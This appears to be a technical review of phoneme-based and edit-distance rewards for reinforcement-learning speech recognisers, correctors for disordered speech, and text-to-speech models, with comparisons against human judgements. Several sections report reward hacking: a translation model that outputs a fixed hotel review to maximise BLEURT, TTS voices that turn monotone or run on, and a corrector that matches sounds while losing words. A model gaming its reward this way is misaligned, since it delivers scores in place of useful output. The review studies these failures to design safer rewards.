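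Phoneme-based rewards have become more common in systems that work with audio. *SwanVoice* describes a reward for speech generation that compares the phonemes and tones a recogniser detects in the generated audio with those of the intended text. *AP-GRPO* (2026) is closer to error correction because its model reconstructs what people with speech disorders meant to say, but its phonetic reward compares the text with the recording rather than with another text.

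## Scoring text against the audio in disordered speech

A corrector's text can be scored against the recording when there is no reference transcript. *AP-GRPO*, published in June 2026, does this for people with speech disorders, using language models that take audio as input. The models first learn from recordings with transcripts. A second stage, which needs no transcripts, uses GRPO to reward text whose phonemes fit the patient's audio.

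The researchers considered rewarding similarity in meaning instead, but that reward would accept "ache" in the transcript when the patient clearly said "pain". A carer might not mind the difference, but it is an error in a record of what the patient said.

### From a recording to a score

Even a badly distorted recording usually contains a few clear words, which the researchers call anchors. To find them, their program runs Whisper on the recording and keeps words of at least three letters with a confidence above 0.85. A companion tool, WhisperX, finds when each anchor starts and ends. The model being trained then writes 32 candidate transcripts. The program searches each transcript for the anchors from left to right and compares the text between them with the corresponding audio.

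A phoneme recogniser splits each stretch of audio into short frames and estimates the probability of every phoneme in each frame. It might give a frame a 70% probability of being T and 20% of being D. People with dysarthria often blur such pairs, so the program adjusts the probabilities with a confusion matrix, a table of how well one phoneme can stand in for another. An exact match has a weight of 1, two different phonemes from the same group (such as T and D) have 0.4, and any other pair has 0.1.

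The program converts the candidate text to phonemes, then predicts how long a person with the condition would take to say each phoneme, using a model of the kind described in *Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis* (2024). If the model predicts that a phoneme will last six frames, the program repeats it six times.

Dynamic time warping then aligns the two sequences, using a table much like the one for Levenshtein distance:

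R(i, j) = cost(i, j) + min[ R(i−1, j), R(i, j−1), R(i−1, j−1) ]

Here i is a frame of audio, j is a position in the stretched phoneme sequence, and the cost is the negative logarithm of the adjusted probability of the phoneme at j in frame i. The phonemes must stay in order, but one phoneme can pair with many frames, so slow speech adds little cost. Every phoneme must pair with at least one frame, so extra words in the text add to the cost.

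Suppose the patient says "pain" (P EY N), each phoneme lasts two frames, and the phoneme recogniser is certain of the phoneme in each of the six frames. If we set the penalty for an exact match to 0, the penalty per frame is −log 0.4, or 0.92, for a phoneme from the same group and −log 0.1, or 2.30, for any other. The program divides the total penalty by the number of frames plus the number of phoneme positions, then negates the result so that higher scores are better.

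| Candidate | Phonemes | Total cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | P EY N | 0 | 0 |
| pane | P EY N | 0 | 0 |
| bane | B EY N | 1.83 | −0.15 |
| ache | EY K | 9.21 | −0.92 |

"Ache" scores far below "pain", as the researchers intended. But the tolerance for blurred consonants also puts "bane" close behind.

The actual program replaces the minimum with a soft minimum, which Cuturi and Blondel (2017) used in *Soft-DTW*:

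softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −γ log Σ exp(−aᵢ / γ)

The soft minimum takes every possible alignment into account and gives the closest ones the most weight. With the researchers' setting of γ = 0.1, the soft minimum of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 is 0.99, barely below the ordinary minimum of 1.0. Cuturi and Blondel wanted a score with a gradient that a network could learn from directly. GRPO uses only the reward's value, not its gradient, so the benefit here is at most a steadier score on noisy audio.

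### Keeping the anchors

A second part of the reward, the gate, depends on how many anchors the candidate keeps, weighted by Whisper's confidence in each:

gate = 0.05 + 0.95 × share of anchors kept

reward = log(gate) + average phonetic score between anchors

Keeping every anchor leaves the reward unchanged, losing half subtracts 0.64, and losing all subtracts 3.00. The researchers also wanted the gate to average at least 0.95. Training gives extra weight to keeping anchors when the average falls below that target, and reduces the extra weight when the average rises above it.

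Work on text correction supports protecting words that the recogniser is confident about. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, trained a language model to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease. They tested it on TORGO, which contains recordings of people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). On speakers with mild to moderate dysarthria, the corrector raised the WER from 10.83% to 20.01%. In one sentence, it changed a correct "teased" to "asked", although the recogniser's confidence in "teased" was 0.99. A version given the confidence scores kept "teased" and had a WER of 10.58%, so using the scores prevented many new errors but barely improved on the original transcripts.

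### Results for four conditions

The researchers tested two base models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, on recordings of people with four conditions. The table gives the WER first after ordinary training on transcripts, then after the added GRPO stage.

| Condition (recordings) | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ALS (TORGO) | 75.0% → 28.9% | 57.0% → 35.8% |
| Cerebral palsy (UASpeech) | 45.1% → 37.0% | 37.6% → 28.6% |
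| Dementia (ADReSSo) | 30.9% → 22.3% | 29.1% → 20.8% |
| Parkinson's disease (SJTU) | 17.2% → 15.9% | 16.2% → 16.8% |

The WER fell in seven of the eight comparisons. It rose slightly, from 16.15% to 16.82%, for Audio Flamingo 3 on Parkinson's speech. The Parkinson's data set has only ten patients, and ordinary training already worked fairly well on it.

The large fall from 75.0% to 28.9% began from a poor starting point. A Gemini model with no training on these recordings had a WER of 49.2% on the same test. Among TORGO's severe speakers, the GRPO stage cut the WER by 112 percentage points, so the WER before that stage must have been at least 112%, which is worse than the 100% an empty transcript would score.

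A WER that high also means the model was inserting many words nobody said. In the researchers' example, the patient said "bat" and the model wrote "bat bay a at". They credit the improvement mainly to fewer such hallucinations, but they did not count insertions separately. They did count errors in content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), which fell from 77.9 to 26.1 per 100 words in the reference. The first figure is higher than the overall WER of 75.0%, which includes errors of all kinds, so they presumably averaged the two differently.

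The TORGO and UASpeech results come from artificial sentences. The researchers joined recordings of single words, with short silences in between, into sequences of about ten words, such as "we do judith but multiflora in upward many". Context is little help in recognizing such a sequence, and the silences may make the words easier to separate than in continuous speech. TORGO also includes real sentences. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on 732 of TORGO's longer utterances. The best system had WERs of about 1% for mild dysarthria, 18% for moderate and 52% for severe. An average WER for TORGO therefore depends heavily on how severe the dysarthria is among the speakers in the test set.

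The test set must have been small, because TORGO has eight speakers with dysarthria, only three of whom have ALS, and the researchers set aside 20% of speakers for testing. Alsayegh and Masood found average WERs of 49.3% and 77.5% for two speakers whose dysarthria was classed as severe, so one speaker could change the result a lot. TORGO's speakers also read many of the same prompts, so a model tested on a new speaker has probably seen most of the words in training. The model had this advantage in both stages of training, but Gemini did not.

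The two base models' scores before any training are even less informative. Both had WERs of around 250% or more on UASpeech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Audio Flamingo 3 writes something other than a transcript when it gets no instruction. With a basic instruction, its WER on dysarthric speech was 16.2%.

### Training with parts of the reward

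The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Omni on TORGO with parts of the reward removed or replaced. Content F1 measures how well the output's content words match those in the reference, and higher is better.

| Training | WER | Content F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Reward for meaning (BERTScore) | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| Gate only | 74.7% | 57.4% |
| Phonetic score only | 69.0% | 28.1% |
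| Both, without predicted durations | 74.0% | 58.1% |
| Both, without the confusion matrix | 37.3% | 62.4% |
| Both, without extra weight on anchors | 49.3% | 57.9% |
| Both, with a fixed extra weight | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| Full method | 28.9% | 66.0% |

Training on the phonetic score alone reduced the WER by six points but halved the content F1. The researchers explain that the model learned to match the sounds of the recording but "forgets to form coherent words". This is direct evidence that maximising a phonetic reward can damage content, and the WER alone would have made the training look successful. The result comes from a single training run, and the paper lists the adjustable weight on anchors as still active, so the run may not have used only the phonetic score.

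The reward for meaning also lowered the content F1. This fits the argument about "ache" and "pain", but it is weak evidence because a sequence such as "we do judith but multiflora" has little meaning to preserve. The WER barely changed, as with the gate alone. Nearly all the candidates kept the anchors, so the gate gave them similar scores and GRPO had little to learn from.

The predicted durations mattered most, and almost all of the improvement disappeared without them. The researchers say the phoneme sequences were then too short for the audio, so all the candidates got similar alignment scores. This is surprising, since dynamic time warping is designed to compare sequences of different lengths. Relying on predicted durations also makes the method harder to extend, because the researchers trained a separate duration model for each condition.

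The extra weight on anchors settled at a different level for each condition, highest for cerebral palsy, followed by ALS, Parkinson's disease and dementia. The researchers interpret the weight as a measure of how much each condition affects articulation. However, the two highest values come from the two data sets in which the researchers joined words together. The paper's figures show that joining the TORGO recordings greatly reduced the share of words that qualified as anchors, so the weight may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data.

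### Weak evidence from severe speech

The method depends on the phoneme recogniser extracting useful information from distorted audio. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested how well phonemes could be recovered from a speech recogniser's internal representations. The phoneme error rate, including tone errors, was about 66% for dysarthric speech and 4% for ordinary synthetic speech.

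The confusion matrix helps only when one phoneme replaces another. Yeo, Liss and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition*, counted phoneme errors in single words spoken in English, Spanish, Italian and Tamil. Substitutions were 18–32% of the expected phonemes at every severity level, while missing phonemes rose from 6–14% at the lowest levels to 20–61% at the highest. When a patient leaves out a sound that the correct word contains, the program still has to pair that sound with a frame where it doesn't fit.

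Yet the method helped speakers with severely disordered speech the most. Poor evidence from the audio may still be enough to rule out a transcript with several invented words, even if it can't distinguish "bane" from "pain".

### Copying, wrong anchors and homophones

Scoring text against the recording removes the automatic reward for copying Whisper's transcript, because the transcript is also scored on how well it fits the audio. In one Parkinson's example, the trained model corrected Whisper's "rewarding work in wait clients" to "rewarding working with clients", which raised the phonetic score from −1.64 to −1.36. The reconstruction also scored higher than Whisper's text in the paper's other three examples.

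But text with a better score can still be wrong. In the "multiflora" sentence, the model wrote "multiform", and the gate still gave it a full score because "multiflora" was not an anchor. The paper gives no score for the correct sentence, so it is unclear whether the reward scored the wrong word higher or the model never produced the right one.

The incentive to copy also returns whenever an anchor is wrong. Suppose a recording has two equally confident anchors and one is wrong. Correcting it lowers the gate's part of the reward by 0.64, so the total reward rises only if the correction raises the phonetic score by more than that. In the Parkinson's example, the whole reconstruction gained only 0.28.

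Speech recognisers commonly make confident mistakes on difficult audio. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added heavy noise to clear speech and found that 10–20% of Whisper's output tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. The same could happen with disordered speech, though they did not test it. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026) warn in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* that training a recogniser on its own confidence can reinforce its mistakes.

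A stricter threshold would remove some wrong anchors, but also some correct ones. At 0.85, most of the longer TORGO sequences already had anchors for less than a fifth of their words. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased the WER from about 29% to 69%.

Scoring against the audio still can't distinguish homophones such as "pain" and "pane", which fit it equally well. G2P mistakes can do more harm here than in a comparison of two texts, where the same mistake can occur on both sides and cancel out, because the recording contains the real pronunciation. If a patient asks for Wale, pronounced "wah lay", and the G2P tool pronounces the name like "whale", the correct spelling scores worse than "wah lay".

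The recording also can't show what a speaker meant to say if they said something else, which is a particular problem in dementia. One ADReSSo reference includes the words "she probably didn't be able to say", and the trained model reproduced them exactly. The speaker probably meant "she probably wasn't able to say", but WER would count that correction as an error.

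## How phoneme scores compare with human judgement

Researchers test automatic scores by asking people to judge transcripts and checking how often the scores match those judgements. Few of these studies include a phoneme score. Those that do suggest that phoneme distance predicts fairly well which of two faulty transcripts people prefer, but poorly predicts whether either one keeps the meaning.

### Choosing between two faulty transcripts

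For *HATS*, first presented in 2023, Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2026) asked 143 French speakers to compare transcripts of radio and television programmes. Each volunteer completed 50 comparisons, reading a reference transcript each time and choosing the better of two faulty versions from different recognisers. At least seven people gave answers for each of the 1,000 references. The volunteers heard no audio and had almost no instructions, so they decided for themselves what made a transcript better.

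The researchers picked difficult pairs of transcripts, including many where two automatic scores disagreed or one score was the same for both. For the reference "encore du rock" ("still rock"), one recogniser produced "corps du rock" ("body of rock") and another produced "encore du rok". Each has one wrong word out of three, so they have the same WER. But "rok" sounds the same as "rock", which gives that transcript a PER of zero, while "corps du rock" is missing one of the nine phonemes in the reference.

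All the raters made the same choice for 371 of the references. The table shows how some of the scores did on those pairs. SemDist turns each sentence into a single vector and compares the vectors. Its result here is for the best of several language models.

| Score | Same choice as raters | Tie | Opposite choice | Same choice, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 14% | 74.5% |
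| CER | 77% | 17% | 6% | 85.5% |
| PER | 80% | 14% | 6% | 87% |
| BERTScore (best version) | 84% | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| SemDist (best version) | 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Bañeras Roux and colleagues suggest that PER does well because people consider how a sentence sounds even when they are reading. French spelling may be a simpler explanation. Many French words end in silent letters, and WER counts a mistake in those letters as a wrong word, while PER ignores it. If readers consider such mistakes minor, PER will match their choices better than WER does, and its advantage over WER may be smaller in other languages. PER's lead over CER is only three points, or about eleven pairs, which could be due to chance.

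### How ties count

The raters had to choose one transcript, but a metric can score both the same. The headline figures of 63%, 77%, 80% and 90% count every tie as a failure, on the grounds that people could tell the transcripts apart. This lowers WER's figure most because WER has few possible values. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* that a three-word reference allows only four values of WER if there are no insertions. SemDist can take any value in a range, so it almost never ties.

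The last column of the table counts each tie as half right, the average result of settling it by coin toss. PER is then three points behind the best semantic score instead of ten. On all 1,000 pairs, including those that divided the raters, the two are almost level, at 72.5% and 73%. The 90% slightly overstates how well semantic scores perform, because it is the best result among ten that the researchers tried on the same pairs. SemDist with a different French language model scored only 65%.

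A tie does much less harm to training than a reward that scores the worse transcript higher. In a GRPO group of just the two transcripts, a tie would teach the model nothing, while a wrong ranking would make the worse transcript more likely. On the unanimous pairs, PER would push training in the wrong direction 6% of the time and the best semantic score 10%. Frequent ties still slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a reward's variance correlated strongly with how much the reward rose early in training, and that accuracy alone might not correlate with that rise.

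### Preferring a transcript and understanding it

Harrington and colleagues' hand analysis of English errors implies that at least 57% of substitutions shared sounds with the right words but lost the meaning. A wrong word that sounds right is therefore usually still a serious error. PER could still do well in the French study because raters only had to say which transcript was better, and they could prefer one that had lost the meaning if the other was worse.

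The number of errors is also an incomplete measure of how bad a transcript is. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics*, the researchers counted how many words or characters someone would have to fix to bring a transcript's SemDist score to an acceptable level. On an earlier version of the French data, with 900 references, SemDist matched unanimous raters 88.8% of the time. The best version of the count matched them 67.9% of the time in words and 79.4% in characters. The researchers conclude that readers judge transcripts by how severe the errors are, not by how many there are. Some of the drop probably comes from ties, since two transcripts can easily have the same whole-number count. Fixing nouns, names and verbs improved SemDist most, but plain phoneme distance doesn't distinguish between types of words.

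### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare the transcripts directly. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models the reference, both transcripts and one worked example, and asked them to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows how often some of these models chose the same transcript as the French raters.

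| Model | Unanimous pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 47% |

The best model judges beat every automatic score, though GPT-4.1 beat SemDist by only about 15 of the unanimous pairs. The smallest model did no better than chance. The worked example may have helped the models a little, since it included instructions to tolerate an added "uh" and to treat a grammatical mistake as worse.

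Choosing between two transcripts seems easier for these models than grading one. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues asked models to label single transcripts as identical, useful, bad or incomprehensible. The French data has no such labels from humans, so they compared the results with SemDist. GPT-4.1's labels had a rank correlation of 0.66 with closeness in meaning as measured by SemDist. The scores of "useful" and "bad" transcripts overlapped heavily, which is a concern because the meaning starts to change at the boundary between those two labels.

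Agreement with one group of people may not carry over to another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each panel's combined ratings were reliable. The 94% therefore describes agreement with volunteers who read French without hearing it. Alexa users might have different priorities, such as getting the right song.

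### The same test in English

In September 2026, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues published an English version, HATS-en, in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*. For this version, 119 people compared four recognisers' transcripts of audiobook recordings, again without hearing the audio. This time they were instructed to choose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand.

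On pairs where the raters were unanimous, WER matched their choice 75.5% of the time and CER, which counts wrong letters, matched it 86.3% of the time. Although the raters' instructions put meaning first, the best version of SemDist, which uses a language model to compare meanings, did only slightly better than CER, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the higher English figures, so the figures don't show that edit distance suits English better than French. In the French study, both transcripts in each pair contained errors. Sharma and colleagues required an error in only one, and their recognisers got only 3% to 8% of words wrong. Many of their pairs therefore probably included a perfect transcript, which any edit distance will rank above a faulty one if it detects the fault. Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a real preference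 in their study. They note that random choices would produce it 25% of the time, which implies three raters per pair. With the seven or more raters in the French study, random choices would be unanimous less than 2% of the time.

HATS-en doesn't include a phoneme score. Its CER results suggest that PER would agree with human raters reasonably well, since spelling and phoneme errors usually occur together. But PER would give a transcript whose only errors are homophones the same score as a perfect one, while a rater would easily pick the perfect one. The transcripts are public, so anyone could test this by running *g2p_en* on them.

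### Sound and meaning in impaired speech

The clearest English evidence on phonemes comes from Phukon and colleagues, who used *g2p_en* to compare recognisers on dysarthric speech. The two best were a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 151 hours of such speech and a small Whisper model with no special training for it. The wav2vec model had the lower WER, 23.3% against 24.6%, but Whisper had the higher BERTScore, 0.74 against 0.69. Their phoneme similarity scores were nearly the same, at 0.929 for wav2vec and 0.927 for Whisper.

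The researchers also used Soundex, an old system for indexing names by sound. It keeps a word's first letter and converts the later consonants to digits, ignoring vowels, so "dog" and "dug" get the same code. Soundex similarity ranked the recognisers in the same order as phoneme similarity, but the gap between them was about nine times as large. The next table breaks down the results by severity of the speaker's dysarthria, with wav2vec first and Whisper second.

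| Severity | WER | Soundex similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 51.5% / 68.4% | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| Medium | 29.8% / 39.3% | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Low | 21.3% / 19.6% | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Very low | 14.7% / 10.7% | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.88 |

Wav2vec's transcripts sounded closer to the reference than Whisper's at every severity level. For the two mildest groups, though, Whisper got fewer words wrong and came closer in meaning, so anyone choosing by sound would have picked the worse recogniser for those groups.

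### Combining sound with meaning

Phukon and colleagues then asked six people to rate 100 transcripts from 1 to 5 for how well a reader could understand the intended meaning. They fitted a weighted sum of three scores to the average ratings:

combined score = 0.40 × logical entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × Soundex similarity

The entailment score is a language model's estimate of the probability that the transcript and the reference each follow logically from the other. It makes up for the main weakness of the other two scores, which can stay high when an error changes the meaning. In the project deadline example, where the transcript drops the word "not", the other two scores would both be high, but an entailment score near zero would bring the total down to around 0.5.

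The combined score correlated at 0.890 with the ratings, more strongly than any of its parts did alone. The raters' correlations with each other ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, so the formula did about as well as another person might. Still, 100 transcripts is a small sample, and the average of six ratings is easier to predict than one person's rating.

The sound score's contribution was statistically significant (p = 0.0002), so closeness in sound contains some information about intelligibility that the two meaning scores do not. But its weight of 0.32 overstates its influence, because average Soundex similarity varied by only 0.05 across the four recognisers, compared with 0.25 for BERTScore. After weighting, the differences in BERTScore change the total more than four times as much. The result also concerns Soundex, and phoneme edit distance might have received a different weight.

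The organisers of a 2025 contest on impaired speech adopted the formula as an official score. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, report that across 29 leading entries it had a correlation of −0.96 with WER, so the two ranked whole systems almost identically. They could still disagree completely on a sentence. When the speaker said "how do you spell exercise", two systems gave these transcripts:

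| Transcript | WER | Combined score | Phoneme edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| how do you feel exercise | 20% | 42% | 3 |
| how to spell exercise | 40% | 90% | 3 |

In the last column, which is based on standard dictionary pronunciations, both transcripts have a phonetic similarity of 0.82. However, a reader could understand what the speaker wanted only from "how to spell exercise". Under GRPO, a phonetic reward would give both transcripts the same advantage, however closely phonetic scores matched human judgements of whole systems.

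### Which transcripts a model can repair

A transcript that sounds right might be useful even if it makes no sense, because a language model could work out the intended words. To test this, Phukon and colleagues had GPT-4 correct 1,441 transcripts from each of three recognisers. The correlation between a transcript's phonetic similarity to the reference and the improvement in WER was statistically significant but only 0.08, so phonetic similarity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in improvement.

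The failures help to explain why, because a few large ones can hide the effect of sound. When the speaker said "open Duolingo", the recogniser wrote "open gulamnba". GPT-4 kept the error and added several words, including "gym NBA", which raised the WER from 50% to 300%. On average, correction lowered the WER of the specially trained wav2vec model from 31.1% to 24.3% but raised Whisper's from 34.7% to 41.0%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model that leaves a transcript alone when it can't improve it might show a stronger relationship.

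### Judging the consequences

People can also judge an error by what it might cause someone to do. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with a speech recogniser's transcripts. For each one, they judged whether relying on the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and how much it mattered.

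Edit distances such as WER and CER did not consistently separate harmless errors from serious ones. Semantic scores did somewhat better, but no type of score was reliable. In one of the paper's examples, "there is some extra bleeding" became "there isn't some extra bleeding", a change of three phonemes that could hide a complication after surgery.

A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose instructions a program had tuned on other examples, matched the clinicians' agreed labels in 90% of 50 test cases. The clinicians' first answers matched those labels in 94% and 80% of cases. With only 50 cases, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be between 82% and 96%.

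Human checks are only useful if the checkers can spot the errors. Harrington and colleagues, despite their training in phonetics, at first missed several errors when they corrected the recogniser's output to make their reference transcripts. They also describe a pilot study in which fewer than half the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. Reading a plausible transcript can make a listener hear those words in the recording. Anyone checking a corrector's output for meaning should therefore compare it with a reference that someone typed from scratch.

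### A good metric can be an unsafe reward

All these studies rated ordinary recogniser output, not text from a model trained to raise the score. High agreement with human judgement shows that the score works on ordinary output. Training on the score changes what the model writes, making it more likely to produce text that the score overrates.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars behaved roughly like human drivers, but the correlation broke down once they trained a model to maximise speed. HATS measures a similar starting correlation, between phoneme scores and human judgement, for ten French recognisers. The correlation could be different for a corrector's outputs, even before the corrector is trained to improve its phoneme score.

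In machine translation, training a model to raise a score has made its translations useless. BLEURT, a neural network that learned to score translations from human ratings, generally matches people's opinions better than older scores such as BLEU. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used it as the reward for an English-to-German translation model. The BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero, because the model had learned to write a glowing German hotel review whatever the input. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up more than a third of its 3,003 test translations.

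BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". Yan and colleagues traced the wording to hotel reviews in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Translation into English didn't collapse with the same reward, so one successful training run doesn't prove that a reward is safe.

Phoneme edit distance can't fail in this way when the program compares the output with a reference transcript. The review has well over a hundred phonemes, so its similarity to "a" would be below 0.01. Only a sentence that sounds exactly like the reference can score 1. Phoneme distance may therefore be a safer reward than BLEURT, even if it matches human opinion less well. Comparing the output with the recognised text doesn't give this protection, because it rewards copying.

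Optimising for a score also makes it less useful for measuring progress. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model write 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used COMET, another learned score, to choose one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. The translations may still have been better, since people often prefer ones chosen this way. But human ratings of a similar system showed that COMET overstated its quality. Scores closely related to the one used for selection were distorted too, and language models acting as judges also gave higher scores to translations they had helped to choose.

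Training a corrector on phoneme distance should therefore make its PER overstate its quality, and probably its CER and WER too, because all three count edits against the same reference. A better test would be to have people compare the corrector's outputs for the same recordings before, during and after training. If PER matched their choices less often as training went on, the reward would be becoming a worse measure of what people prefer. No one seems to have published such a test for a phonetic reward.

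## Speech systems that improved their score and got worse

The closest published evidence on long training with an edit-distance reward comes from text-to-speech. The model reads a text aloud, a recogniser transcribes the audio, and a program rewards the model for how closely the transcript matches the text, usually measured in words or characters. In one such system, the transcripts became more accurate while the voice became monotone. Other systems, some trained partly or wholly on different scores, produced recordings that were far too long, broke off early or filled up with pauses.

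### Accurate words in a monotone

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speak Korean on customer service calls. They started with a model trained on 36,000 hours of Korean speech and 18 hours of one woman talking to customers. They then used GRPO on 1.6 million texts, rewarding speech that was transcribed accurately as a proxy for speech that was natural and intelligible.

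To check the result, the researchers had 27 people compare pairs of recordings without knowing which system had made each one. The listeners cast 596 votes on which recording sounded more natural in pitch and flow. The researchers then converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Version | CER | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.90% | 1150 |
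| Reward for accurate transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
| Same reward plus speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The system trained with the reward for accurate transcription had the lowest character error rate (CER) and also the lowest listener rating of the nine systems compared. Its rating was 396 points below the original voice's, which by the standard Elo formula means that people would prefer the original about nine times in ten. The test had only 50 sentences, so the improvement in CER may amount to a few characters, but the drop in rating is too large to be chance. Measurements showed that the rating fell because the trained voice varied much less in pitch than the original.

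Transcription accuracy gives a model no reason to keep its pitch lively, but it also gives no obvious reason to flatten it. The second part of the reward may explain the change. Besides CER, it used the probability that Whisper, the recogniser, gave to the text:

accuracy = 1 − tanh(a × CER)

reward = 1 / (0.6 / accuracy + 0.4 / likelihood score)

The constant a controls how quickly errors lower the reward, and both components lie between 0 and 1. Suppose Whisper transcribes two recordings of a sentence perfectly, but the likelihood score is 0.8 for the lively one and 0.9 for the flat one. Their rewards are 0.91 and 0.96. In a GRPO group of these two, the flat recording gets an advantage of +1 and the lively one −1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation however small it is. The starting model made few errors, so differences in the likelihood score probably determined the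 advantages in many groups. If Whisper gives flat speech slightly higher likelihood scores, that would be enough to push the model toward flat speech.

Shin and colleagues did not test this explanation or train on CER alone. They don't mention a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether one would have preserved the pitch. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, published the same month, warned that CER is insensitive to prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. It recommended adding a likelihood score, which the Korean reward already included.

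### A second reward that made things worse

Shin and colleagues next added a reward for sounding like the target speaker. A neural network turned each voice into a vector, and the program compared the vectors. Similarity to the speaker rose, but the CER reached 42.63%. The model often kept going after it had read the text, producing very long recordings.

The paper describes this as partial reward hacking, though training may simply have broken down. The formula gives a low total whenever one component is low. If a is 3, a value that other researchers have used, an output with a CER of 42.63% can score at most 0.25, compared with 0.95 for one with a CER of 2.90%. However, the reported CERs are averages. If a few endless recordings had CERs of several hundred percent, they would raise the average CER a great deal but lower the average reward only a little, because tanh levels off. The paper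 reports neither the rewards nor the spread of errors.

Raising speaker similarity is not always harmful. In *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026), reinforcement learning raised it on all three test sets, while English WER fell from 1.27% to 1.08% and CER on difficult Chinese sentences fell from 7.08% to 6.29%. CER on ordinary Chinese sentences rose slightly, from 0.74% to 0.77%. However, none of these scores measure whether the voice sounds flat.

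### Asking listeners instead

The remedy in the Korean study was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs. In each round, the model generated recordings, people picked the better one in each of 200 pairs, and training made the preferred recordings more likely relative to the rejected ones. Training also limited how far the model could move from the previous round's version.

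All three rounds beat the GRPO versions by a wide margin, but only the second beat the original model. Its 40-point lead implies that listeners would prefer it to the original about 56% of the time. Each system averaged roughly 130 comparisons, so a lead that small could easily be luck. The ratings show that a few hundred human judgements can train a voice without ruining its pitch, but they are weaker evidence that the judgements improved it. Every round also had a higher CER than the original model.

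### A reward for Japanese pronunciation

A Japanese study comes closer to a phonetic reward. Most kanji, the characters that Japanese borrowed from Chinese, have several readings. The character for "person" is read "hito" on its own but "jin" in the word for a Japanese person. If a synthetic voice picks the wrong reading, an ordinary recogniser may still use context to write the right character, in which case the reward doesn't penalise the mistake.

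*Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a recogniser that transcribes speech into kana, the characters that spell out Japanese sounds. The reward falls as the edit distance between this transcript and the correct reading rises. The paper compares it with an otherwise identical reward based on ordinary spelling. The goal was to produce correct readings in speech of normal quality. The table shows the error on the tested kanji, measured in kana, and the CER in ordinary spelling.

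| Training | Kanji reading error | Same, second recogniser | Ordinary CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.77% | 16.69% | 6.08% |
| Ordinary spelling rewarded | 9.65% | 14.78% | 4.10% |
| Kana rewarded | 7.17% | 11.52% | 4.15% |

Compared with the ordinary reward, the kana reward cut reading errors by about 26% and hardly changed the ordinary CER. Reading errors also fell by 22% when measured with the second recogniser, which was not used in training, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the first. This is good evidence that training on an edit distance between sounds can improve pronunciation more than training on one between spellings.

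The figures come from models trained with a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues tracked output length during training and found that, without the penalty, the kana reward more than doubled the average length within the first few thousand steps, while the ordinary reward changed it only moderately. A penalty with a weight of 0.04 prevented most of the growth, and the version of the model they selected produced recordings 98.5% as long as the original model's.

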